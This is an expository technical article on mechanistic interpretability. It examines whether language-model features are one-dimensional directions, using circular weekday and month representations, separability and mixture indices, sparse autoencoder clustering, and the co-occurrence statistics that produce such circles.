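# Circular, Curved and Onion Representations as Counterexamples to One-Dimensional Linear Features

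## What the picture of one-dimensional linear features claims

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a vector, to the next. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the network computes with them. Much of their work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a network stores each concept as one direction in the space of possible vectors, and that each vector is a sum of such directions. Several findings fit this hypothesis badly. Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and numbers along curves. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can store the order of the items in the size of vectors, using the same directions for every position. This scheme is known as an onion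 representation. Researchers disagree on whether the hypothesis needs only a modest revision or is wrong to treat directions as the basic units.

### Points, directions and sums

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. This list is called the hidden state, or activation. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, so four thousand numbers fix a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space. Lengths and angles in that space follow the same arithmetic as on paper. A direction is an arrow from the zero point and is also written as a list of numbers.

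A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its hidden state, for instance that the text is in French or that it is a question. What form the representation takes is the matter in dispute. On the simplest account every feature has one fixed direction, and the amount along it gives the feature's strength. This is a one-dimensional linear feature. For an input t the hidden state is then

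x(t) = Σᵢ fᵢ(t) vᵢ

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, an arrow of length one, and fᵢ(t) is the strength of that feature on that input. The strength may depend on the text in a very complicated way. Only the step from strengths to hidden state has to be linear, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stressed.

A hidden state of just two numbers is enough to show how reading works. Let "French" have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "question" the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which stand at right angles. A text with strength 2 for French and strength 1 for question gives

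2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2).

We can recover the French strength by taking the dot product of the hidden state with the French direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results: 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2. The same operation with the question direction gives 1. If a third feature, "mentions a dog", has the direction (1, 0), its dot product is 0.4 even though the text mentions no dog. A plane can't contain a third direction at right angles to the other two, so the French and question features contribute to the dog feature's dot product. This effect is called interference.

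A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with d. In superposition, a network uses such directions to store more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This works when features are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero on any one input. A nonlinear step can also remove some of the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products of the hidden state with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers the strengths exactly. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the hidden state is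 zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

Features stored as a weighted sum may still be hard to read. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) therefore separate linear representation, where the state is a weighted sum, from linear accessibility, where a dot product recovers each feature's strength. They also point out that the vector for reading a feature need not be the vector that writes it. Their illustration uses the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose the network writes cat along (1, 0) and happy along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. Reading cat with (1, −0.75) and happy with (0, 1.25) still gives exact answers, because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's writing direction.

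Linear reading needs more dimensions than nonlinear reading, though. Garg and colleagues proved that when at most k of m features are active at once, a network needs roughly k² log m dimensions to recover every feature's strength to a fixed accuracy with dot products, whereas about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice for a nonlinear decoder. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A language model therefore has plenty of room for superposition, but this does not show whether the things it stores are single directions.

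### From word analogies to superposition

The idea is older than large language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that adding and subtracting word vectors, the lists of numbers that a small network learns for words, could capture relationships between words. King minus man plus woman gave a vector near queen, as if one direction led from male words to female ones. The result is less general than its fame suggests. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

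Elhage and colleagues turned the intuition into a hypothesis about networks in general. They trained toy networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

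Elhage and colleagues also gave reasons to expect real networks to represent features as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can pick up a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. They considered nonlinear codes too, such as one that packs two numbers into one by rounding the first to a coarse grid and storing the second in the gaps between grid points. They thought networks were unlikely to use such codes widely, because the codes would be hard to learn in training and the network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them. This was a guess, and they listed the use of nonlinear representations among their open questions.

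The hypothesis spread quickly anyway. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it.

### How researchers look for features

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of hidden states spreads out most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on, without assuming a theory of features. Plotting the states along two or three of these principal components can reveal a ring or a curve in the high-dimensional cloud. The method returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, so it cannot list features in superposition. It also ranks directions by spread, which may have little to do with what the network uses. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which researchers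 replaced the values along one high-variance direction with values from other inputs, at every position after the first token, and the output barely changed.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to undo the superposition sum. It has one very wide middle layer, and each unit in that layer corresponds to one direction in a learned dictionary. The encoder computes each dictionary element's strength by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state x, adding an offset, and applying a ReLU. The decoder multiplies each strength by that element's direction and adds up the results to rebuild x. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and the rebuilt version, plus a penalty on the strengths so that only a few elements are active at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language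 model, using 8 billion hidden states and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements. They chose a simple encoder because a more powerful search might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

Many papers call the dictionary elements "features", which assumes that they are the features the network uses. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two and cite a finding that autoencoders whose directions hardly move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A sparse autoencoder can only output single directions with single strengths, so it will describe even a circle or a curve in those terms. Such a description is therefore no evidence that the network works that way.

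To train a linear probe, a researcher chooses a property, collects hidden states labeled for it, say French or not French, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the label. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the information is present and a dot product can read it. Success doesn't show that the network uses the information, because even networks with random weights make many properties linearly readable. Nor does failure show that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues consider a one-number hidden state equal to the strength of one feature minus the strength of another, where each is either 0 or 1. If the two are rarely active together, a ReLU reads both almost perfectly, but the best linear reading explains only half the variance of each.

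Whether a representation looks linear also depends on which property researchers probe for. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black stones from white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear code. But linear probes for "my stone" against "your stone" were right 99% of the time. Anyone who proposes a new counterexample has to consider whether it would also disappear if they probed for a different property.

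In activation patching, a researcher changes a hidden state during a run and observes the effect on the output. For example, the researcher can run the network on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copy the hidden state at "Italy" into the France run at the same position and layer. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied state contained information about the country in a form that later layers use. But this method copies everything in the state, so it reveals little about where in the state the country is represented.

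Distributed alignment search narrows this down. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis, which means that the researcher swaps coordinates only after turning the axes. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, with a base state h_b and a source state h_s, the new state is

Rᵀ[(I − Π) R h_b + Π R h_s].

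The method learns the rotation R, and Π picks out a fixed number of the rotated coordinates. In the two-number example above, the right rotation turns the base state (0.4, 2.2) into the pair (2, 1), the strengths of French and question. Suppose the source is an English text with strength 3 for question, so its pair is (0, 3). Replacing only the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 1), and rotating back gives (−0.8, 0.6), the state of a question that is not in French.

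To find R, the researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following and works out what it would answer if one of its variables took the source's value. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, then adjusts R in small steps until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy measures how often they match. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score of 1 on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network.

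The original method required a manual search for the size of the subspace, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a variant that learns it. A perfect score does not prove that the subspace is a basic unit. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, but this representation broke down into smaller representations of which words were present. The representation they found for whether two items are equal did not break down into representations of the items. The method also swaps only linear subspaces, so it will miss a variable that the network stores in some other way.

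### Two claims under one name

The hypothesis has historically joined two claims, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, pull apart. One is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line. The other is that hidden states are sparse sums of these representations. The additive claim can survive the loss of the one-dimensional claim. If the day of the week took two coordinates, the hidden state could still be a sum,

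x(t) = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(t),

where fᵢ(t) is now a short list of coordinates and Vᵢ holds one direction for each. Chris Olah, one of the authors of the 2022 paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition had run the two claims together.

Adding concept vectors does not by itself record how the concepts are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. The sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same whichever animal is on top. A network can distinguish the two cases by multiplying each vector by a different matrix before adding, so that the pair (x, y) becomes Ax + By. The result is still a sum of directions, but each concept has a separate direction for each position it can occupy, so a dictionary would list the concept several times. Onion codes also represent order,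 but they reuse each concept's direction across positions.

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith distinguished two readings of the hypothesis by how many features they cover. In the weak form, some or many of the features that networks use are directions. In the strong form, all or the vast majority are. Lee and colleagues shorten this to "some" and "all", but a single sound counterexample would refute only "all", not "the vast majority". Refuting "the vast majority" would require counting features, and there is no agreed way to do that.

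The weak form has the opposite problem of being almost impossible to refute. If a feature is not a direction, a defender can always reply that it was not one of the "some" features the hypothesis covers. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a given model, at a given layer and on given data, and specifying whether the claim is about how the representation forms or whether the network uses it. Probes provide evidence about formation, and interventions such as patching provide evidence about use.

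### What would count against the picture

A finding can conflict with this picture in three ways, some more serious than others. The least serious is a feature that needs several dimensions. The standard candidate is the circle of weekdays, where the day is represented in a plane rather than along any single direction. If this holds up, the "all" version of the strong form is false, but the claim that activations are sums of features is unaffected. However, the plane could also be described as two ordinary one-dimensional features that happen to occur together, so the case depends on a test that can distinguish these descriptions.

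A feature might also have no direction or subspace of its own. In an onion code, several items of a sequence share the same directions and can be told apart only by the magnitude at which the network added each one. Distributed alignment search should then fail to find information that the network has, because there is no fixed subspace to swap. This is a stronger counterexample to the hypothesis than a feature that needs a plane, because allowing planes as well as lines does not account for it.

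The most serious possibility is that there are no separable units to find. Elhage and colleagues call a representation decomposable if it splits into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of the others, and they consider this the most important property. Describing features as either lines or planes assumes decomposability. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A plot of one ring or curve cannot settle that question. Better evidence against separable units would be dictionaries that never converge on a common list of features as they grow, or parts whose meaning changes with whatever else is present. Shi and colleagues document that dictionary elements split, absorb one another and vary between training runs, but a flawed method would produce those symptoms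 even in a network that had separable units.

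## How to tell a two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional ones

A plot of the weekdays in a ring shows that two coordinates vary with the day, but not that they form a single two-dimensional feature. Cities plotted by latitude and longitude also form a visible shape in a plane, yet a network could store latitude and longitude as separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues proposed a definition that distinguishes these cases and turned it into two scores. They then searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models with public weights, for planes that hold a single feature.

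### Two ways to split a feature

They define a d-dimensional feature as a function that maps some of the possible inputs to lists of d numbers. The feature is active only on those inputs. For example, a function that maps each number token to its value is a one-dimensional feature, active only on number tokens. Some inputs are far more common in text than others, so the function's outputs form a cloud of points that is denser in some places than others. Whether the feature counts as a unit depends only on this cloud.

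A feature f is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split its coordinates into two parts,

Rf + c = (a, b),

whose joint distribution p(a, b) meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that the feature is separable:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

Knowing a then gives no information about b. Engels and colleagues give the example of the latitude and longitude of place names. These coordinates are nearly but not fully independent, because cities stand on land and continents are not rectangles. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud is always separable, because its coordinates become independent once the axes line up with its longest and shortest directions.

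The second condition is that the feature is a mixture:

p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1.

The factor δ(b) means that b is exactly zero. A share w of the points therefore lies on a line, or on a flat set of lower dimension than the whole, and the remaining points all lie off it. Dog breed is an example, if the network gives every breed its own direction. A token that names a poodle then has strength zero along the Labrador direction, and vice versa. In a plot of the two directions, every point lies on one axis or the other, so there is no benefit to calling the plane a single feature.

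A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. The rotation matters because researchers choose the axes of a plot, and two independent features can look dependent on badly chosen axes.

### Four points and seven points

Suppose the four seasons are equally common and a network places them evenly on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). On these axes the coordinates depend on each other, since the second must be 0 if the first is 1. Mutual information measures this dependence as the average number of bits we learn about one coordinate from the other, which here is 1 bit.

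Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the points at the corners of a square, (±0.71, ±0.71). The first coordinate is positive for spring and summer and negative for autumn and winter. The second is positive for summer and autumn and negative for winter and spring. Each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the sign of the other, so the mutual information between them is zero. The seasons are therefore separable into two independent yes-or-no features, even though the plot shows a perfect ring.

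Seven equally likely weekdays do not come apart in this way. Put the first axis through one of the seven points. The other six then form three pairs, and the two points in a pair have the same first coordinate. The first coordinate therefore takes four values, one with probability 1/7 and three with probability 2/7. The second coordinate is different for every day, so it determines the first completely. The mutual information is then all the uncertainty in the first coordinate:

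(1/7) log₂ 7 + 3 × (2/7) log₂ (7/2) ≈ 1.95 bits.

This is the minimum. At any rotation of the axes without such pairs, each coordinate alone identifies the day, and the mutual information rises to log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. The points can never pair up along both axes at once, because no two chords of a regular heptagon are at right angles.

The heptagon is therefore not separable, but it is still a mixture if we take the definition literally. We can draw a line through any two of the points, then rotate and shift the axes so that b is zero along that line. Two of the seven days then have b = 0 and the other five do not, which satisfies the second condition with w = 2/7. The same construction works for any finite set of exact points, so the literal definition would make every concept with a fixed list of values reducible, however its points are arranged.

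A little noise reverses this result. If each day's point is a small blur, no line contains a positive share of the cloud, so the heptagon counts as irreducible. But so does a blurred version of the dog-breed code, for the same reason. The result under the strict definition therefore depends on whether the noise is exactly zero, which has nothing to do with how the network represents days or dogs. Hidden states always vary somewhat with context, and an estimate from a finite sample will never show perfect independence, so a usable definition has to allow degrees of reducibility.

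### Two indices in place of a yes or no

The separability index is the least mutual information over all the ways of splitting the coordinates:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

A low S means that some choice of axes nearly separates the feature into two one-dimensional ones. The square of seasons has S = 0, and the exact heptagon has S ≈ 1.95 bits.

The ε-mixture index replaces the line in the second condition with a thin band:

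M_ε(f) = max over v, c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ).

In a plane, v and c define a line, and v · f + c is proportional to the distance of the point f from that line. The square root is the typical size of v · f + c over all the points. With ε = 0.1, the index is the largest share of points, over all choices of line, that lie within a tenth of the typical distance from the line. A high value means the feature is close to a mixture.

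This index distinguishes codes that are treated the same under the strict definition. Suppose a network gave each day of the week its own direction, at right angles to the others, with strength 1 on that day and 0 otherwise. Along Monday's direction, six of the seven days have the value zero, so the index is 6/7. On the exact heptagon, no band of the permitted width contains more than two points, so the index is 2/7, or about 0.29. For a continuous circle, the index is about 0.22, because a band just inside the edge follows the curve for some distance.

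To estimate S for a two-dimensional cloud, Engels and colleagues centered and rescaled the points, sorted them into a 40-by-40 grid, and computed the mutual information at each of 1,000 angles. To estimate M, they used gradient descent to position the band so that it held as many points as possible, starting with soft edges and sharpening them over 10,000 steps. In tests on artificial clouds, one built to be reducible scored M = 0.64 and S = 0.37 bits, while an irreducible one scored M = 0.18 and S = 2.68 bits.

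The definition does not set a threshold. Engels and colleagues described a cloud with M = 0.18 as unlikely to be a mixture and another with M = 0.26 as likely to be one. By that standard, the exact heptagon would be a likely mixture. The indices are more useful for comparing clouds than for classifying a single one.

### Hidden states as sums of irreducible features

With these definitions, Engels and colleagues restated the superposition hypothesis. The hidden state is still the sum Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ(t), with many more features than the space has dimensions, but each fᵢ must be irreducible as well as sparse and low-dimensional. Any two of the matrices Vᵢ, which hold the features' directions, must be δ-orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of a unit vector in one feature's subspace with a unit vector in the other's is at most δ in absolute value. The nearly perpendicular subspaces can now be planes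 or larger subspaces as well as lines.

Any state that fits the two-dimensional hypothesis also fits the one-dimensional one, because every point in a plane is a sum of components along two perpendicular axes. The two-dimensional hypothesis is stricter in that it treats inseparable coordinates as one feature, while the one-dimensional hypothesis lets the strengths along the two axes depend on each other in any way. It also avoids an arbitrary choice of axes, since any perpendicular pair describes a ring equally well.

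The first version of *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) also required any group of features to be mutually independent on the inputs where they are all active. This would be hard to satisfy in language, because particular topics, places and dates occur together in ordinary text. The published wording omits this requirement, but the surrounding text still describes the hypothesis as assuming that features are independent.

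Larger features use up room. Engels and colleagues proved that a d-dimensional space can hold at least

(1/d_max) exp(C (d/d_max²) δ²)

pairwise δ-orthogonal subspaces of up to d_max dimensions each, for some constant C. The number still grows exponentially with d, but the exponent shrinks with the square of the feature size. Their upper bound is far higher than this lower one, so the true cost is uncertain, and the calculation assumes the worst case, in which every feature has the maximum size. If the lower bound is close to the truth, a network has good reason to spend several dimensions only on concepts that need them.

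Recovering the individual features from their sum is a further problem. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) adds a noise term to the hypothesis and a limit s on how many features are active at once. Given the full list of subspaces, a known algorithm is guaranteed to identify the active ones in a noise-free state if s < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest overlap between subspaces. With an overlap of 0.1, up to five features can be active. Researchers studying a language model don't have this list, so they have to find the subspaces first.

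### Why sparsity covers a circle with many vectors

The search relies on a side effect of sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary elements are enough to span a plane, but if the feature is irreducible, both have to be active for nearly every point. If one were usually zero, most points would lie on a line and the feature would be close to a mixture. The sparsity penalty discourages using two active elements at once, so a dictionary with room to spare will tend to place many elements around the circle, so that each point has one nearby that can approximate it well on its own.

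The point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius 1, (0.71, 0.71), shows how an extra dictionary element can lower the loss. The loss here is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the total strength. With one element along each axis, the best strengths are both 0.61, and the loss is 0.131. With a third element along the diagonal, using that element alone at strength 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.095. The first two elements already reach every point of the plane, so the third lowers the loss on this part of the circle without adding to what the dictionary can express.

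Dalili and Mahdavi proved more generally that, for points spread evenly over a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, adding any new direction within the feature's subspace to a perpendicular basis strictly lowers the average loss if the penalty is not too large. Their proof assumes that the encoder finds the best strengths for each input and that the penalty applies to their total. It does not show that the same holds for an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of its strongest elements.

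Their other result covers a hard limit on the number of active elements. If at most k elements may be active on a feature of d dimensions, with k < d, then reaching every point of radius t to within an error ε takes at least

C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

elements, where C is a constant that does not depend on ε. For a circle and one active element, this number grows in proportion to 1/ε. Plain geometry gives the actual figures. Sixteen evenly spaced lines through the center come within a tenth of the radius of every point on the circle, and 158 come within a hundredth. Twice as many elements are necessary if strengths can't be negative, as in a standard sparse autoencoder. If two elements may be active together, two lines reach every point exactly.

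Engels and colleagues saw the same tendency when they trained small autoencoders on an artificial circle. With two elements, both were active on every point and the sparsity loss was 1.93. With ten, the elements spread out around the circle, only some were active on each point, and the loss fell to about 1.27. A second training run with ten elements put them at different angles and reached nearly the same loss. The individual directions are therefore arbitrary, which makes it harder to interpret a dictionary one element at a time. But a group of elements that point in similar directions and together span a plane is still a sign of a two-dimensional feature.

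### The search, step by step

The first step is to group dictionary elements by cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is their dot product. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If ten elements are spaced evenly on a circle, each has a similarity of 0.81 with its two neighbors. Elements on opposite sides have a similarity of −1, but a chain of neighbors links them, so a method that follows such chains will put the whole ring in one group.

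For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues grouped the roughly 25,000 elements of a published layer 7 autoencoder into 1,000 clusters using spectral clustering, a standard method for splitting a network of similarities into groups. For Mistral 7B, they trained autoencoders with 65,536 elements on three layers, using over a billion tokens. Spectral clustering was impractical at that size, so they linked each element to its two nearest neighbors, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. On layer 8, this gave roughly 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 elements.

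The threshold matters more than the number of neighbors. If it is too low, nearly everything merges into one cluster, and if it is too high, the weekday cluster breaks into single elements. In between, the weekday cluster is reasonably stable. However, this procedure would miss a ring that the dictionary covers sparsely, because five evenly spaced elements on a flat circle are 72 degrees apart and have a similarity of only 0.31.

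The second step isolates what each cluster contributes. The autoencoder encodes a hidden state, and the researchers set every element outside the cluster to zero before decoding, which leaves the part of the hidden state that the cluster accounts for. They discard states on which no element of the cluster is active. Repeating this over many states gives one cloud of points per cluster, with most of the other information in those states, such as grammar and topic, removed.

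In the third step, the researchers project this cloud onto its first and second principal components, then the second and third, the third and fourth, and the fourth and fifth. A person can inspect each flat projection and score it with the two indices. Averaging the scores over these planes is a shortcut, because the definition requires a search over every split of the whole feature, which would be much slower.

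Engels and colleagues first tested the procedure on artificial data with a known answer. They placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, drew each point from one of the circles, and trained an autoencoder with 64 elements. Nearly every element in use lay in one of the two planes, and clustering recovered both circles almost exactly. The test was easy because only one circle was active at a time and the planes did not overlap.

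### Days, months and years

In GPT-2, the researchers found three clusters that formed rings in the right order, for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they found rings for days and months. Tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday on the day ring, and tokens for "winter" fell between December and January on the month ring. The autoencoder had no labels for any of this, so the rings are unlikely to be an artifact of using a probe to look for circles.

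The ring usually lay outside the plane of the first two principal components. In GPT-2, it appeared in the second and third components for days and months, and in the third and fourth for years. Engels and colleagues interpret the first component as intensity, because the ring's radius varies with it. They suggest that the whole shape is like a cone, with strongly active points on a wide ring and weakly active ones near the tip. The feature therefore has three dimensions, and the usual plot of the ring shows the cone from above.

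Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that autoencoders devoted ever more dictionary elements to circles of fixed radius, but not to artificial shapes whose points vary in distance from the center. The cone's points vary in this way too. The dictionary used several elements for the weekday feature, which is why they formed a cluster, but other cone-shaped features might get too few to form one.

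The researchers found the rings by eye and then scored them. In the plane that shows the ring, the GPT-2 weekday cluster had M = 0.475 and S = 0.951 bits. M is well above the exact heptagon's 0.29 and close to the square's 0.5, while S is well below the heptagon's 1.95. Varying intensity probably explains part of the gap, since weakly active points crowd around the center and a single band through the middle contains them all. The weekday ring would fail by the standard implied in the comments on the artificial clouds, where 0.26 already suggested a mixture. The case for the ring rests on comparison with typical clusters in the same dictionary, which look more reducible on both indices.

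Engels and colleagues averaged each index over the four planes and ranked all 1,000 clusters by (1 − M) × S. Days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. Under a second ranking, which sorted the clusters by each index separately and kept the better of the two positions, they came 8th, 105th and 12th. The three clusters therefore came near the top of a list that takes no account of meaning, although the position of the months depends heavily on how the indices are combined. Because people had already picked out these clusters for their shape, the ranking is a check on the rings rather than an independent discovery of them.

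### Few rings and a purely statistical test

Engels and colleagues examined about 500 GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 Mistral 7B clusters. Beyond the calendar rings, they found nothing in Mistral 7B that was both easy to interpret and clearly irreducible. They could not explain why. Some high-scoring clusters may represent something that nobody has recognized; eight GPT-2 clusters ranked above the weekday cluster. Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions and show no recognizable shape in a flat projection. The clustering may also be too weak, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) later found that regrouping elements after training is possible but unreliable. Or such features may be rare, in which case the "vast majority" reading of the strong form could still be true.

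The other limit is that the definition depends on how often each input occurs, so a feature's classification can change with the text even when the network stays the same. Suppose a network places the twelve months evenly on a circle. If all twelve are equally common, S is about 1.58 bits. If the text consists of quarterly reports that mention only January, April, July and October, the four points form a square, S drops to zero, and the month feature becomes two independent binary features.

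Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on how the network uses the information. Given a fixed set of prompts for a task, a subspace qualifies if replacing its part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from another prompt always produces the other prompt's answer. The representation is multidimensional if the smallest qualifying subspace has more than one dimension. This definition would not depend on how common each month is, but it requires a task the model can do and prompts to test it on, so it cannot guide an open-ended search through a dictionary. They kept the statistical definition for finding candidates, and intervened on the rings to test separately whether models compute with them.

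## Why days and months end up on a circle

The way people use the names of days and months can lead a model to arrange them in a circle, even if it never has to count days or add months. In Wikipedia articles, "January" appears near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". A network that compresses such patterns into vectors will tend to place the months on a circle.

### From a table of similarities to a circle

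Suppose the similarity of two weekdays depends only on how far apart they are in the week. Let it be 1 for a day and itself, 0.6 for neighbors, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart, which is the largest possible distance because the week wraps around. Monday's similarities to the seven days, from Monday to Sunday, are then

1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6.

Tuesday's row is the same list moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front, and the other rows continue the pattern. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

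Suppose a model gives each day a vector, and the dot product of any two vectors equals the similarity of the two days. We can find these vectors from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of seven numbers, one per day, that the table multiplies by a single factor, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives every day one coordinate, scaled by the square root of the eigenvalue.

For a circulant table with this mirror symmetry, the eigenvectors are waves that complete a whole number of cycles in a week. To see why, number the days j = 0 to 6 and take the wave cos(2πkj/7), which completes k cycles. The two days at distance d from day j have wave values that add up to

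cos(2πk(j + d)/7) + cos(2πk(j − d)/7) = 2 cos(2πkd/7) cos(2πkj/7).

The first factor on the right depends on the distance but not on the day. The table therefore multiplies the whole wave by a single number,

λₖ = 1 + 2 [0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.3 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)].

The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. The eigenvalues are 3.00 for the constant part (k = 0), then 1.43, 0.32 and 0.25 for the pairs with one, two and three cycles.

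The constant part is identical for every day, and principal component analysis removes it by subtracting the average. The largest remaining pair places day j at

0.64 × (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)),

which is a circle with the days in calendar order. It accounts for 72% of the variation among the seven vectors. The rest lies in two smaller circles in other planes, where successive days are two-sevenths and three-sevenths of a turn apart.

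The calendar order depends on the similarity between days falling with distance. If the similarities at distances one, two and three were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the leading pair would be the one with two cycles over the week. The plot would still show a circle, but Monday's neighbors would be Thursday and Friday.

Sequences that don't wrap around, such as years, also produce waves, but the leading ones form an open, horseshoe-like curve instead of a loop. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* attributes the same shape in plots of gene activity to principal components that look like sines and cosines.

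### Months in Wikipedia and in Gemma

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, applied this mathematics to real word counts. They began with word vectors, also called word embeddings, which stay the same in every context. Earlier work had shown that word2vec, a standard algorithm for learning these vectors, approximately fits their dot products to a table with entries

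M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)).

Here P_ij is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P_i P_j is how often we would expect them to if they occurred independently. A pair that occurs together at the expected rate gets 0, and a pair at twice that rate gets 0.67. If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, the month part of the table is circulant. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry.

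In Wikipedia, the entries fell roughly exponentially with the interval. This allowed them to predict the relative size of each wave. A wave with n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to

1 / √(1 + (πσn)²),

where σ describes how slowly the co-occurrence falls off. Slower waves are always larger, so the circle appears in the first two principal components. The third holds a wave with two cycles a year, which bends the circle into a saddle, like a Pringle. For years, the theory predicts an open curve with similar ripples.

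To test this, they computed embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart. They also took hidden states from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Both the embeddings and the hidden states showed the predicted circle for months and curve for years. They also tested US states, where the slowest waves across the map came first. They did not test weekdays.

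Their comparisons for months were mostly visual. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the match numerically on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. They replaced each entry of the month table with the average for all pairs of months separated by the same interval, and these averages explained 87% of the variation in the original. The median step between months was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 in the second, against predictions of 30 and 60. After alignment, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled.

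The exceptions also fit the statistical account. "May" sits off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the principal components. In Gemma, it was also out of place when the prompt was only the word, but when a sentence showed that it meant the month, the distortion faded over the layers. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the interval between years is no longer the only thing that matters. The theory predicted the absolute size of the waves less accurately, because the real table has many negative eigenvalues and the simple version of the theory assumes there are none.

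The circle does not require the months to occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry to zero, as if the months co-occurred only by chance, and the months still formed a ring in 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The information came from seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". December and January resemble each other because they occur near similar words. Adding ten seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

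They explain this with a model in which the time of year raises or lowers the frequency of many words at once. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words, so deleting the 144 month–month entries hardly changes the leading waves. The limit on dimensions matters because embeddings with unlimited dimensions could reproduce the deleted entries exactly.

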